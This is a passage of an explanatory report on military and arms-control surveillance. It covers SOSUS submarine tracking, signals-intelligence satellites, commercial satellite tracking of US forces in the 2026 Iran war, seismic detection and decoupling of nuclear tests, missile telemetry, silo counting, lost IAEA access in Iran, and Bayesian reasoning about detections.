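SOSUS was most useful at choke points. Soviet submarines sailing from the Kola Peninsula had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. Before SOSUS, the Navy planned to watch such gaps with a line of submarines, spaced at twice the range of their sonar. If each could detect a target 30 miles away, a 600-mile gap would need ten submarines on station, and about 30 in all if each spent a third of its time there. The Navy could not keep up such a line in peacetime, so it needed warning of when to form one, but the line was itself one of its main sources of warning. In October 1962,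 during the Cuban missile crisis, the Navy set up a barrier of ten submarines and supporting aircraft off Newfoundland, but five Soviet submarines that had left the Kola Peninsula early that month were already past it. No one detected them until they met the American ships around Cuba.

A permanent array on the seabed avoided this circular problem because it was always in place. It made the first detection, so the Navy needed only enough aircraft and submarines to follow up the contacts. The array's operators could also get advance warning from other sources. Satellites and agents gave warning before the *Batfish* trail, and the Navy also had radio direction finders in several countries and listening stations in Norway to detect when a missile submarine was leaving port, according to an extract from a book by Norman Polmar and Kenneth Moore that USS Nautilus republished.

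If American aircraft had turned up above every Soviet submarine that SOSUS detected, Moscow would soon have worked out how they were being found. For years, therefore, the intelligence officials in charge released SOSUS data reluctantly, and aircraft following up a contact used only passive sensors, which send out no signal that a submarine could detect. Crews often practised on diesel fishing trawlers, which sound much like a diesel submarine recharging its batteries.

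According to DOSITS, the system was largest in the late 1980s, when it had 11 shore facilities, 14 ships towing arrays more than 8,000 feet long, and about 4,000 people. The number of shore stations had fallen from 20 in the mid-1970s because better cables let engineers lay arrays farther from land, and one centre in Virginia replaced all the coastal stations in the Atlantic and Caribbean. Four thousand people is a small force for watching much of two oceans, but the figure leaves out the crews of the aircraft and submarines that followed up the contacts. Without them, the system could rarely pinpoint what it had detected.

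### Satellites that intercept radar

Surface ships are easier to see than submarines, but there are many more of them, spread over a large ocean. Warships use radar to navigate and to find aircraft, and some of the radar signals escape into space. From the 1960s the US Naval Research Laboratory built a series of satellites called POPPY to intercept them. The satellites first collected signals from radars on Soviet territory, and analysts noticed only later that some of the sources were moving.

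In a secret 1981 interview, which the US government declassified in March 2026, Reid Mayo, who led the work, described how this happened. As The Space Review's *Pinning the tail on the Moskva* recounts, analysts picked up an unfamiliar radar that left Sevastopol, moved around the Black Sea for four or five days, returned to port for three weeks and went out again. In the spring of 1968 it passed Istanbul and entered the Mediterranean, where waiting American observers saw a new helicopter carrier, the *Moskva*. Analysts had followed the ship's construction in satellite photographs since 1963, and could tell from the helicopters assigned to it that it was meant to hunt submarines. Now they could match the ship to its radar.

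They could do so because no other ship had that radar. Within about two years the Soviet navy had fitted it to a second helicopter carrier and a cruiser, so the signal alone no longer identified the *Moskva*. The signal could still show that a ship with the new radar was operating, long before the ship left Soviet waters.

When Mayo and two colleagues briefed Admiral Thomas Moorer, then head of the US Navy, in April 1968, Moorer was furious that no one had told him about the POPPY satellites. President Johnson kept asking him whether Soviet ships were heading for Cuba, and Moorer did not have enough aircraft to search for them. With a satellite position only hours old, he could send one aircraft to the right place.

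How old the position is matters a great deal, because the area to be searched grows with the square of the delay. If a ship can move at speed *v* in any direction, then after a time *t* it lies somewhere in a circle of area

π(*vt*)².

Most American signals satellites recorded what they intercepted and played it back later, but POPPY relayed it at once if a ground station was in view. In 1971, during an exercise off San Diego, the Navy and the National Reconnaissance Office, which ran the country's spy satellites, tested whether two other types of satellite could do similar work. Reports took an average of two hours and five minutes to reach the Navy, according to The Space Review's *Shipkillers*. In that time a ship at 20 knots can travel about 42 nautical miles, which leaves some 5,500 square nautical miles to search. The satellites saw each ship only about twice a day, and in the 12 hours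 between sightings it could travel 240 nautical miles. Analysts could not follow individual ships from one day to the next.

They could not even tell how well the satellites had done. They matched 122 of the 158 satellite reports to known ship positions, but they had positions for only 20 of the 40 ships in the exercise, so the other 36 reports might have been errors or ships that nobody had plotted. The satellites also did not report some ships, but the Navy had kept no detailed record of when each ship's radar was on, so the satellites might have missed those ships or the ships might have had their radar off.

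Ships could avoid interception by staying silent, and Soviet commanders sometimes switched on their radars for only a few moments. A satellite with its own radar could find a silent ship, and the US Navy studied several such designs between 1960 and 1979. It built none of them because they were expensive and their radar could not tell a warship from an oil tanker. The Soviet Union did build radar satellites, and used them with satellites that intercepted signals, which could help identify the ships the radar found. Cote writes that the Soviet system never fully lived up to its promise. The Americans continued to rely on intercepting signals, and in 1976 began to replace POPPY with PARCAE, which used groups of three satellites to locate a ship.

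### Putting the sources together

Each of these sensors gave occasional, partial sightings. To work out where the Soviet fleet was, someone had to decide which sightings belonged to the same ship. The US Navy set up a network of centres to do this, called the Ocean Surveillance Information System. *The Naval Intelligence Underpinnings of Reagan's Maritime Strategy* (Ford and Rosenberg, 2005) describes how the network grew from a centre at Rota in Spain, which opened in 1970 to support the American fleet in the Mediterranean. By 1972 there was another in Japan, and the Navy set up others in London, Hawaii and Virginia, with a central office at Suitland in Maryland.

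Analysts at these centres combined underwater sound, radar signals, intercepted messages and photographs. If a ship switched off its radar, it might still appear in a photograph, and analysts could use its last known course and speed to estimate where to look. They also tracked American, allied and merchant ships to reduce false alarms. If a contact matched the known course of a freighter, there was no need to send an aircraft to check it.

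By about 1980 American commanders could track Soviet ships better than ever before, but they had long misjudged the ships' wartime purpose. Most American admirals assumed that in a war the Soviet navy would attack convoys to Europe in the Atlantic, as Germany had done. A 1978 US Navy pamphlet described this as one of the Soviet navy's most important missions. A few analysts who read Soviet military writings disagreed. Robert Herrick argued in 1968 that the Soviet navy was essentially defensive, and researchers at the Center for Naval Analyses concluded in the 1970s that its main task would be to protect its own missile submarines close to home.

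The Navy did not accept this until the late 1970s and early 1980s, when intercepted messages and human sources high in the Soviet leadership confirmed it. What Soviet officers wrote and said settled a question that years of tracking had not. In 1982 an American intelligence estimate ranked attacks on shipping last among the Soviet navy's four main tasks.

### Spies and quieter submarines

The Soviet navy made itself harder to watch by keeping its missile submarines behind the choke points and making its newer submarines quieter.

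Watching a choke point is useful only as long as the target has to pass through it. From 1973, the Soviet Union's Delta-class submarines could avoid the arrays between Greenland and Britain because their missiles had ranges of 3,500 to 4,500 miles. They could reach American targets from the Barents Sea, where Soviet ships and aircraft could also protect them.

Quieting took longer. John Walker, a communications specialist in the US Navy, sold secret messages to the Soviet Union from 1968 until his arrest in 1985, and recruited another specialist, Jerry Whitworth, to help him. DOSITS reports that their information helped Soviet intelligence learn about SOSUS and how well it worked, and that the Soviet navy responded by quieting its submarines. Cote connects the spying with the other change. American analysts had been puzzled in the late 1970s to see the Soviet navy devote its exercises to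 protecting missile submarines near home, and they understood why when they learned that Walker had revealed how vulnerable those submarines were. (Cote dates this discovery to 1981, four years before Walker's arrest.)

Both accounts may be right, but Walker alone does not explain the quieting. Ewing and Worzel had published their work on the sound channel in 1948, so the principle was no secret. American officials had expected quieter Soviet submarines since the early 1960s and were repeatedly surprised when they did not appear. In 1965 a senior Navy official, Robert Morse, told Congress that there was "no real magic" in the American methods, though putting them into practice was not easy. Engineers had to mount the machinery on flexible supports to keep its vibration from reaching the hull, and then check every part. When a new American submarine, the *Gurnard*, proved surprisingly noisy,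 the Navy traced the noise to many small defects in parts from its suppliers.

The first Soviet submarine quiet enough to surprise the Americans, the Victor III, went to sea in 1978, ten years after Walker began spying. The Akula class followed in the mid-1980s with better propellers, which Soviet factories could make using milling machines from the Japanese company Toshiba. Walker probably helped persuade Moscow that quieting was worth the money, but Soviet shipyards then needed years to achieve it.

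Quieter submarines were much harder for SOSUS to detect. In the deep channel, sound spreads mainly sideways, so its intensity falls roughly in proportion to distance. Leaving other losses aside, if a submarine's strongest tone has a tenth of its former power, an array can detect it only a tenth as far away, and the area the array covers shrinks to a hundredth. An Akula could evade SOSUS altogether. When Akulas began to patrol within missile range of the United States, one participant in the search said that "the entire Navy had to deploy" to find and hold a single submarine. Distant watch had required few ships and aircraft because submarines were loud, but the Navy again needed many to track each quiet one.

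Distant watch depends on a signature that the target can reduce once it knows the signature matters. The Soviet case shows how slow and expensive reducing it can be. SOSUS worked against Soviet nuclear submarines for about twenty years, and even in the 1980s Soviet missile submarines were still louder than the best Soviet attack submarines.

By 2010 the American system had shrunk to two shore facilities, five towed-array ships (all in the Pacific) and about 1,000 people, because the Soviet fleet had gone and better technology needed fewer operators. But modern diesel-electric submarines are even harder to hear than the last Soviet nuclear ones. The Navy had already begun to develop two other approaches. One is to send out powerful low-frequency sound and listen for the echo, which works even if the target is silent. But the sound has to travel both ways, and echoes from the seabed can hide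 the target's. The other is to lay many simple sensors on the seabed. Each covers only a small cone of water above it, so monitoring the same area takes far more equipment. The US Navy does not publish how well its present network performs, but the British-led operation of early 2026 showed that navies can still track some submarines once they have found them.

### Commercial tracking of American forces in 2026

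For most of this history, only a superpower could watch a fleet from space. In late February 2026, as the United States gathered forces for a war with Iran, the Chinese company MizarVision began publishing satellite pictures of those forces on social media. The company, which owned no satellites, used AI to identify aircraft, radars and ships in pictures already on the market, and combined the results with public flight data.

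According to FlightGlobal's *Chinese intelligence company tracking US military assets during Iran operations*, MizarVision showed F-22 fighters at an Israeli air base about a day before the American and Israeli attack began on 28 February. It also followed the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* after the ship left Crete. To follow a second carrier, the *Abraham Lincoln*, it again used cueing, with a public flight-tracking service as the coarse sensor. It traced a Navy patrol aircraft from Bahrain to a part of the Arabian Sea where the carrier was known to be, and inferred that the aircraft was protecting the carrier.

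The source of the pictures is less clear. Some observers doubted that Chinese satellites could produce such sharp images. A group of Chinese scholars and former officers said that most of the pictures came from American and European companies. Vantor, one of the largest American suppliers, said it sold nothing to Chinese customers.

Observers also disagree about how much the pictures helped Iran. Iranian missiles and drones struck several of the places that MizarVision had shown, but the Americans had used some of these bases for years, and Iran had little need of the company's pictures to find them. It may not have known, though, where particular aircraft and radars were on a given day. Five weeks into the war, American officials and analysts were still divided over whether any adversary was using such services, according to a Washington Post report summarised by NDTV. IBTimes UK's *Chinese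 Firms Used AI Satellites to Show Iran Exactly Where US Troops* cites an ABC News report of 5 April that the US Defense Intelligence Agency believed Iran was using the published data to plan strikes.

On 8 May the United States imposed sanctions on MizarVision and two other Chinese firms. JNS's *Trump admin sanctions three Chinese firms providing satellite imagery of US assets* describes a different accusation against each. MizarVision had published its material openly. The Earth Eye had allegedly sent pictures directly to Iran, and Chang Guang, which operates satellites, had allegedly photographed American and allied sites at Iran's request. Such private deliveries would be worth more to Iran than public posts, because Iran could choose the target and the time.

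The most serious allegation is that Iran obtained pictures of an air base in Jordan from Chinese sources before a strike there on 17 July killed three American servicemen. The Wall Street Journal reported this, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Chinese sources gave satelite imagery to Iran for strikes on US bases*. A Russian summary, Monavista Daily's *КНР подозревают в передаче Ирану спутниковых снимков для удара по базе США* (2026), adds that American officials did not name the suppliers or confirm that Beijing was directly involved, and that Chinese officials disputed the charge and asked for more evidence.

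Bases are easier to locate than ships because they do not move. A picture taken yesterday still gives the exact position of a runway, but a carrier at 30 knots can be 720 nautical miles away after a day. To attack a ship, Iran would need frequent updates on its position. Hindustan Times' *Chinese satellite intel helped Iran target US bases, track Hormuz ships* (2026) describes a report in September that Chinese data had improved Iran's ability to track ships through the Strait of Hormuz. Such data would be most useful in a strait, where ships have little room to turn aside and an observer knows roughly where they will be next.

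American forces can make this kind of tracking harder. A crew can switch off the transponder that flight-tracking services rely on, at some risk to other air traffic. Hiding a carrier from a camera is much more difficult, so the US government also tried to limit the supply of pictures. In April it asked American companies, but not Chinese satellite operators, to withhold images of the Middle East. Planet Labs, one of the American companies, restricted access to all such images taken since 9 March.

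## Reading a weapons programme from its traces

Unlike a fleet, which already exists when a rival starts to watch it, a weapons programme may have no weapon yet. An observer therefore has to judge what it will produce, and when, from purchases, buildings, people and tests. The early traces leave the most time to respond, but they are the easiest to explain as innocent activity.

### From purchases to deployment

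A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, in which the share of one isotope, uranium-235, is far above its natural 0.7 per cent. Many countries enrich uranium in centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at very high speed. Few firms make the special steel, bearings and electrical equipment that centrifuges need, so a buyer leaves traces in export records and ships' cargoes. In October 2003 Western officials diverted a German-owned ship to Italy and found centrifuge parts bound for Libya, which was still years from a bomb. Analysts can also misread purchases, as American analysts did when they mistook Iraq's aluminium rocket tubes for centrifuge parts.

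Facilities take years to build, and some give off detectable traces for as long as they run. A reactor sheds heat, and a plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas that is hard to trap. A centrifuge plant gives off much less and can fit underground. Iran was building one inside a mountain at Fordow when the United States, Britain and France revealed it in September 2009, more than two years before the plant began to enrich uranium.

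Scientists can also reveal a secret programme when they stop publishing. In 1942, three years before the first American nuclear test, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb in secret. The missing papers suggested that a programme existed, but the Soviet government needed spies to find out how large and how advanced it was.

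A nuclear test is much harder to explain innocently, but it comes late. The periods below are rough, and programmes vary a good deal.

| Stage | Typical traces | Warning before a usable weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Materials and purchases | Orders for uranium, special metals and machine tools | Often years |
| Facilities | Construction, heat, power lines, escaping gases | Usually years, less if the plant is underground |
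| People | Recruitment, travel, a halt in publications | Often years, but with little detail |
| Tests | Seismic waves, radioactive debris, radio signals from missiles | Months or years for a missile, little or none for a first bomb |
| Deployment | Silos, bases, trained units | None for the first weapons, some for the rest of the force |

### Debris from the first Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949 in Kazakhstan and did not announce it. On 3 September an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive dust on a paper filter. Other aircraft then followed the cloud, and chemists analysed the samples to find out whether the dust came from a bomb or a reactor.

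They could tell from its age. Fission produces many radioactive isotopes at once, in known proportions, and each decays at its own rate. After *t* days, the share of an isotope that remains is

2^(−*t*/*T*),

where *T* is its half-life, the time in which half of it decays. Molybdenum-99 has a half-life of 2.75 days and barium-140 one of 12.75 days. Eight days after an explosion, 13 per cent of the molybdenum and 65 per cent of the barium remain, so the ratio between them has fallen to about a fifth of its starting value. A chemist who measures the ratio can work back to the date. If several pairs of isotopes give the same date, all the fission happened at one moment, as it does in a bomb. A reactor makes these isotopes for months on end, so its debris has no single date.

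The analysts dated the explosion to within a few days and concluded that the bomb had used plutonium. President Truman announced the test on 23 September. The sampling flights had worked very well, but American intelligence had thought mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. It had missed or misread the earlier stages, so the warning came only after the test.

In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, partly because they could not agree on how many inspections to allow. Most of the debris from an underground test stays buried, so observers have since relied mainly on the waves the test sends through the ground.

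### Estimating the size of an underground test

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs the main international network for detecting nuclear tests. The treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, bans all nuclear explosions but has not entered into force. The network listens for sound in the air and the sea, samples the air for radioactive particles and gases, and records ground motion. In February 2026 the organisation's head, Robert Floyd, said that the network could detect tests equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more and had detected all six of North Korea's declared tests (CTBTO, 2026).

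Seismologists measure the size of an event by its magnitude, a logarithmic scale on which one unit means a tenfold difference in ground motion. For waves that pass through the earth's interior, they use body-wave magnitude, or *m*b. Past tests of known size link it to yield, the energy of the explosion in kilotons (thousands of tons) of TNT. A National Academies review gives this relation for the Soviet test site in eastern Kazakhstan:

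*m*b = 4.45 + 0.77 log₁₀ *Y*,

where *Y* is the yield. It holds for explosions below 150 kilotons that are well coupled, meaning that the surrounding rock takes up the full force of the blast. The logarithm of one is zero, so a one-kiloton test in this hard rock has a magnitude of 4.45. A more recent study, *Seismic Magnitudes of Underground Nuclear Explosion Signals and Their Uses*, puts it at 4.55.

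The constants depend on the geology. At the American test site in Nevada, where the ground absorbs more of the waves' energy, the same review gives 3.87 + 0.86 log₁₀ *Y*. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to a 150-kiloton test in Kazakhstan would estimate its yield at about 420 kilotons. This mattered in the 1980s because the superpowers had agreed to a limit of 150 kilotons, and the Reagan administration charged that the Soviet Union had probably exceeded it. Many seismologists replied that the Soviet tests looked too large only because the US government had not allowed enough for the difference in geology.

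### Muffling a test in a cavity

A state can make a test look smaller by exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity, a technique called decoupling. In an ordinary test, the blast melts and crushes the nearby rock and pushes the rock farther away outwards, which produces strong seismic waves. In a big enough cavity, most of the energy goes into heating and compressing the gas inside. The pressure on the walls stays low enough for the rock to spring back without breaking, so the waves are much weaker.

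The best measurement comes from a 1966 American test in Mississippi, described in the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012). American engineers exploded a 0.38-kiloton device in a cavity that an earlier test had left in a salt dome. The seismic waves were about 72 times weaker than those of an ordinary test of that size. Magnitude is a logarithm, so dividing the wave height by *D* subtracts log₁₀ *D*:

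*m*b in a cavity = *m*b without one − log₁₀ *D*.

When *D* is 70, the magnitude of a one-kiloton test falls from 4.45 to 2.6. The Council's figure for salt in western Kazakhstan is 2.4, because explosions at the depth it assumes have magnitudes about 0.2 lower.

Such a cavity is hard to make. A common rule is that the gas pressure on the walls should not exceed half the pressure from the weight of the rock above. Under that rule, a state would need a sphere about 73 metres across to fully muffle a five-kiloton explosion in salt 900 metres down. It would have to remove and dispose of about 200,000 cubic metres of salt without attracting attention.

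A cavity that is too small weakens the seismic waves much less. In 1976 the Soviet Union set off an explosion of eight to ten kilotons in a cavity 74 metres wide at Azgir in Kazakhstan, and the cavity weakened the waves by a factor of only 12 to 15. Kitov (2026) writes in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020, using waveform* that this test stayed hidden from seismic stations outside the Soviet Union. That seems wrong, because the Council reports a magnitude of 4.06 and clear recordings as far away as Canada.

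A cavity also muffles fast vibrations less than slow ones. The Council estimates that fully decoupling a one-kiloton test reduces slow vibrations by a factor of about 70, but those at 25 cycles per second by only about 10. Stations around the Chinese test site can often record vibrations of up to 20 cycles per second. Even when the waves are muffled, radioactive gas can escape through cracks in hard rock. For these reasons, the Council's seismologists did not think countries of concern to the United States could hide tests of one to ten kilotons by reducing the waves 50 to 100 times. They were less confident about much smaller tests.

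### Telling explosions from earthquakes

An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, producing strong compressional waves, which move rock back and forth along the wave's path. In an earthquake, two masses of rock slide past each other, producing strong shear waves, which move rock from side to side. Analysts compare the heights of the two kinds of wave to tell an explosion from an earthquake. They also estimate the depth of the source, because nobody can place a bomb 30 kilometres down.

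Another method compares body waves with surface waves, which travel along the ground. An earthquake usually produces much larger surface waves than an explosion of the same body-wave magnitude. Fyen and Ringdal (1993) found this difference when they compared an earthquake with a large Chinese test of May 1992, using recordings from an array in Norway. The surface waves from a Chinese test in October 1993 were barely visible above the background noise, which helped to identify it as an explosion, because an earthquake of that magnitude would have produced waves well above the noise. Fyen and Ringdal could not measure the surface waves from a small earthquake aftershock that month. The method therefore works badly for small events, which are the ones a state might hope to hide.

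Analysts can also compare a signal with recordings of earlier earthquakes and tests. In February 2022 an event of magnitude 4.8 occurred about 25 kilometres from the tunnels at Lop Nor, the Chinese nuclear test site in Xinjiang. Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022), in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake*, found that the waves looked more like those of past earthquakes in the area than those of past tests. In 1997 the CIA at first mistook a weaker earthquake for a Russian test, as analysts at the Polish institute PISM (2026) recalled when the United States made a similar accusation against China.

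### The Lop Nor event of June 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a US undersecretary of state, said that China had carried out nuclear tests, including one on 22 June 2020, and had used decoupling to hide them. He also said that China had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its obligations as a signatory of the test-ban treaty. China called the charge groundless and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries.

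On 17 February another State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, said that a station in Kazakhstan, some 720 kilometres away, had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75. He saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion. In NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026), Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian organisation that monitors nuclear tests, said that the ratio of the different seismic waves fitted an explosion. But the signal was weak and came from a single station, so the event could still have been natural.

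The CTBTO confirmed the same day that its network had detected two very small events at 9:18 UTC, 12 seconds apart. Yeaw had spoken of one explosion. Both events were far below the 500-tonne level, and the CTBTO said it was "not possible to assess the cause of these events with confidence" from these data alone. The positions it published are about 60 kilometres apart, and both are more than 100 kilometres from the site's tunnels, as located by Gibbons and colleagues. These distances do not rule out a test at the site, because NORSAR warned that nobody could determine the location precisely.

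If the event was an explosion, its magnitude roughly indicates its size. The table uses the formula for eastern Kazakhstan. Liang gives a 20- to 40-fold reduction for cavities in hard rock such as that at Lop Nor, and Kitov gives a 5- to 10-fold reduction for long, tunnel-like cavities.

| Assumed conditions | Reduction in the waves | Yield for magnitude 2.75 |
|---|---|---|
| No cavity | None | About 6 tons |
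| Tunnel-like cavity | 5 to 10 times | About 50 to 120 tons |
| Large cavity in hard rock | 20 to 40 times | About 300 to 750 tons |

The formula is based on larger tests, so the figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. Still, a muffled test of a few hundred tons would fit both the recording and the American claim, though a small earthquake would also fit the recording.

Small events are common in the region. Kitov searched the network's recordings from 21 to 23 June 2020 for signals resembling those of known events. He found 30 events across a wide area around Lop Nor, 12 of them on 22 June. The CTBTO's official bulletin listed only one of the 30, a magnitude 3.87 event that he thought too strong to be the alleged test. Most of the 30 occurred during working hours, which suggests mining. The search was automatic, and no analyst had yet reviewed the results.

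CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* also found nothing conclusive for or against the charge. China has been drilling and building at the site in recent years, but this shows only that it could be preparing for something. The United States may have better evidence. The National Research Council judged American monitoring superior to the CTBTO's, but noted that secrecy limits its use in diplomacy.

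A test this small could still be useful. Liang, citing the Council, writes that explosions below 100 tons can help with safety tests and simple low-yield weapons. With explosions between 100 tons and a kiloton, a state could work on better designs for the implosion that sets off a bomb.

On 30 September 2026 the United States set off conventional explosives underground to improve its ability to detect low-yield nuclear tests (*US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*, The Straits Times, 2026). The experiment imitated a decoupled test in a tunnel, according to Trevithick's *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (2026). It may help analysts interpret future signals, and perhaps the 2020 recording. An inspection at Lop Nor might help more, but the CTBTO cannot carry one out until the treaty enters into force, which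 still requires ratification by nine countries.

### Missile telemetry

Missiles also need tests, which take place in the open air. During a test flight, a missile radios measurements of its acceleration, fuel flow and temperature to its engineers. A rival with a suitable antenna can also record these measurements, known as telemetry.

An analyst can estimate a missile's mass from its telemetry. Suppose an engine with constant thrust burns 500 kilograms of fuel a second, and the acceleration it produces doubles over 30 seconds. The missile has lost 15,000 kilograms, and its mass must have halved because the same thrust now produces twice the acceleration. Its mass has therefore fallen from 30,000 kilograms to 15,000. A similar calculation near the end of the last stage's burn helps the analyst estimate how heavy a load the missile can carry. Telemetry may also show the upper stage turning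 and slowing to release several warheads, one after another.

The United States had listening stations in northern Iran, within range of a major Soviet launch site, until it lost them in the 1979 revolution. It later set up stations in western China with the Chinese government's help. By then the Soviet Union was encrypting some of its telemetry. The 1991 START treaty largely banned this and required both countries to exchange recordings. New START, which replaced it in 2011, required them to exchange data on at most five launches a year.

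To learn how many missiles a state has built, analysts look for the places where it keeps them.

### Counting silos after New START

A missile silo is a deep concrete shaft with a heavy lid. It takes many months to build and cannot be moved. In June 2021 Decker Eveleth and Jeffrey Lewis, researchers at the Middlebury Institute in California, reported 119 silos under construction in the desert near Yumen in north-western China. Eveleth had found them by searching commercial satellite pictures for large domes like those Chinese crews had used to hide similar work at a known missile training site. Within two months other researchers had found two more silo fields, and analysts later put the total at about 320.

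The Pentagon said in December 2025 that China had probably loaded more than 100 missiles into the three fields. Outsiders had therefore learned of the fields well before China filled them, but the silo count gave only a very loose idea of the number of weapons. The 320 silos would hold about 107 warheads if China filled a third of them with single-warhead missiles, and 960 if it filled them all with missiles carrying three warheads each.

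Until recently, the United States and Russia could check such numbers in each other's forces. New START limited each to 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, inspectors chose a missile, and the host's crew opened its nose so that the inspectors could count the warheads, which stayed covered. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, according to StratNews Global.

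American satellites can still count Russian silos, submarines and bombers, but either country could add warheads to its missiles without changing anything visible from orbit. An American Minuteman III now carries one warhead but can carry up to three. The two governments used to exchange lists of their forces twice a year, which each could compare with its own observations. Until the treaty lapsed, it barred each country from interfering with the other's satellites or hiding weapons from them.

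### Iran without inspectors

Outsiders can lose information about a nuclear programme when inspectors lose access, as happened in Iran. Before June 2025, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly visited Iran's declared enrichment plants and measured its uranium. Then Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and a second war began in February 2026. By November 2026 the agency had regained access only to the Bushehr power plant, which its inspectors visited in September, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*.

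When the bombing began on 13 June 2025, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) points out that this still widely quoted estimate describes the stock on that date, not what Iran has today. Some of the uranium may lie under rubble, and Iran may have moved the rest. Uranium is so dense that a few ordinary trucks could carry the whole stock, and it gives off too little radiation for a satellite to detect.

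The stock contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb, so the stock might be enough for about ten if Iran enriched it further. Most weapon designs use uranium enriched to about 90 per cent, and reaching 60 per cent takes well over nine tenths of the work needed to reach 90. If Iran still has the material and a working centrifuge plant, outsiders might have only weeks of warning before Iran had enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb, though it would still have to build the bomb.

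Iran may have such a plant. On 12 June 2025 it told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. Weiss (2026) reports in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access to nuclear* that they have never seen the plant. Diplomats suspect it is in a tunnel network at Isfahan. Satellites have photographed vehicles near the tunnels, but the pictures do not show what the vehicles were carrying or whether the plant can run.

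In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for failing to meet its obligations. In November the agency said it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material out of weapons work. This finding does not prove that Iran has diverted any. Iran says its programme is peaceful, and the agency lacks the access to confirm or refute this.

### Missile silos and fermenters

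A missile silo is easier to judge from outside than a tunnel at Isfahan, partly because a silo has little use except to launch missiles. Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* compares weapons technologies on two variables to explain why states can agree to limit some but not others. The variables are distinguishability, which is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and integration, which is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

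An observer can judge how distinguishable a technology's military and civilian uses are from its physical features, how states develop it, where they deploy it, and how fast they could convert it from civilian to military use. In the 1970s, for example, American and Soviet space rockets stood above ground at launch centres, while many long-range missiles sat in underground silos at isolated sites. Integration, or how widely a state uses a technology, affects inspections more than distant observation, because wider use means the state risks more secrets by letting anyone in. An inspector who visits a factory to check on one kind of armed drone may learn about many other products, including weapons that the agreement does not cover.

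| | Easy to tell from civilian uses | Hard to tell from civilian uses |
|---|---|---|
| Few uses | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to an agreement | Nuclear technology: inspectors need close access, but states can often accept it |
| Many uses | Warships and aircraft: states limit inspections and rely more on their own intelligence | Drones and cyber weapons: inspectors need close access, and states usually refuse it |

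Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 technologies in this way. They found agreements on long-range missiles and nuclear technology, but almost none on technologies that are both hard to distinguish and widely used. The pattern supports their argument, although they had to judge where each technology belonged. They do not claim that technology alone decides whether states agree. Their scheme also helps explain why losing inspectors matters so much in Iran. Centrifuges that enrich uranium for reactor fuel can also enrich it for a bomb, so outsiders need to know what is inside the plant.

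Biological weapons are harder still to watch. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) contrasts silos with fermenters, the tanks in which companies grow microbes. The same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. A satellite can photograph the building, and export records may show who bought the tank, but neither shows what is growing in it. Taking a sample would help, but the company may want to keep inspectors out to protect valuable processes in the same building. The 1972 convention banning biological weapons still has no permanent system of inspections. Daley also blames ordinary politics for this, including disputes over export controls and defensive research. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then hid a large weapons programme behind a civilian pharmaceutical organisation.

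## What a detection or an empty search proves

An observer who searches for a hidden weapons programme usually finds nothing, or finds something that might have an innocent cause. Either result should change the observer's opinion, and how much depends on how good the search was and how likely the programme seemed beforehand. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, combines these two factors.

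### Bayes' rule in numbers

The rule needs three probabilities. The prior, *p*, is the probability that the programme exists, as judged before the search. The detection rate, *d*, is the chance that the search raises an alarm if the programme exists. The false alarm rate, *f*, is the chance that it raises one if there is no programme. Then

probability after an alarm = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

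probability after an empty search = *p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)).

Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a country has a hidden programme, and that a search detects 70 per cent of programmes but raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of countries without one. Imagine 1,000 such countries, of which 200 have a programme and 800 do not. The search raises an alarm in 140 of the 200 and in 40 of the 800. So 140 of the 180 alarms are real, and an alarm raises the probability of a programme from 20 per cent to about 78 per cent. The other 820 searches find nothing, but 60 of those countries have a programme. An empty search therefore lowers the probability to about 7 per cent, but does not prove that there is no programme.

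With a prior of 1 per cent, only ten of the 1,000 countries have a programme. The search finds seven of them and raises about 50 false alarms among the rest, so a country that triggers an alarm now has only about a 12 per cent chance of having a programme. The chance is lower than before because programmes are much rarer, though the sensor is just as accurate.

The arithmetic is quicker with odds. A probability of 20 per cent is odds of one to four. An alarm multiplies the odds by *d*/*f*, which is 14 in this example, and an empty search multiplies them by (1 − *d*)/(1 − *f*), or about 0.32. If *d* and *f* are equal, both factors are one, and neither result changes the odds.

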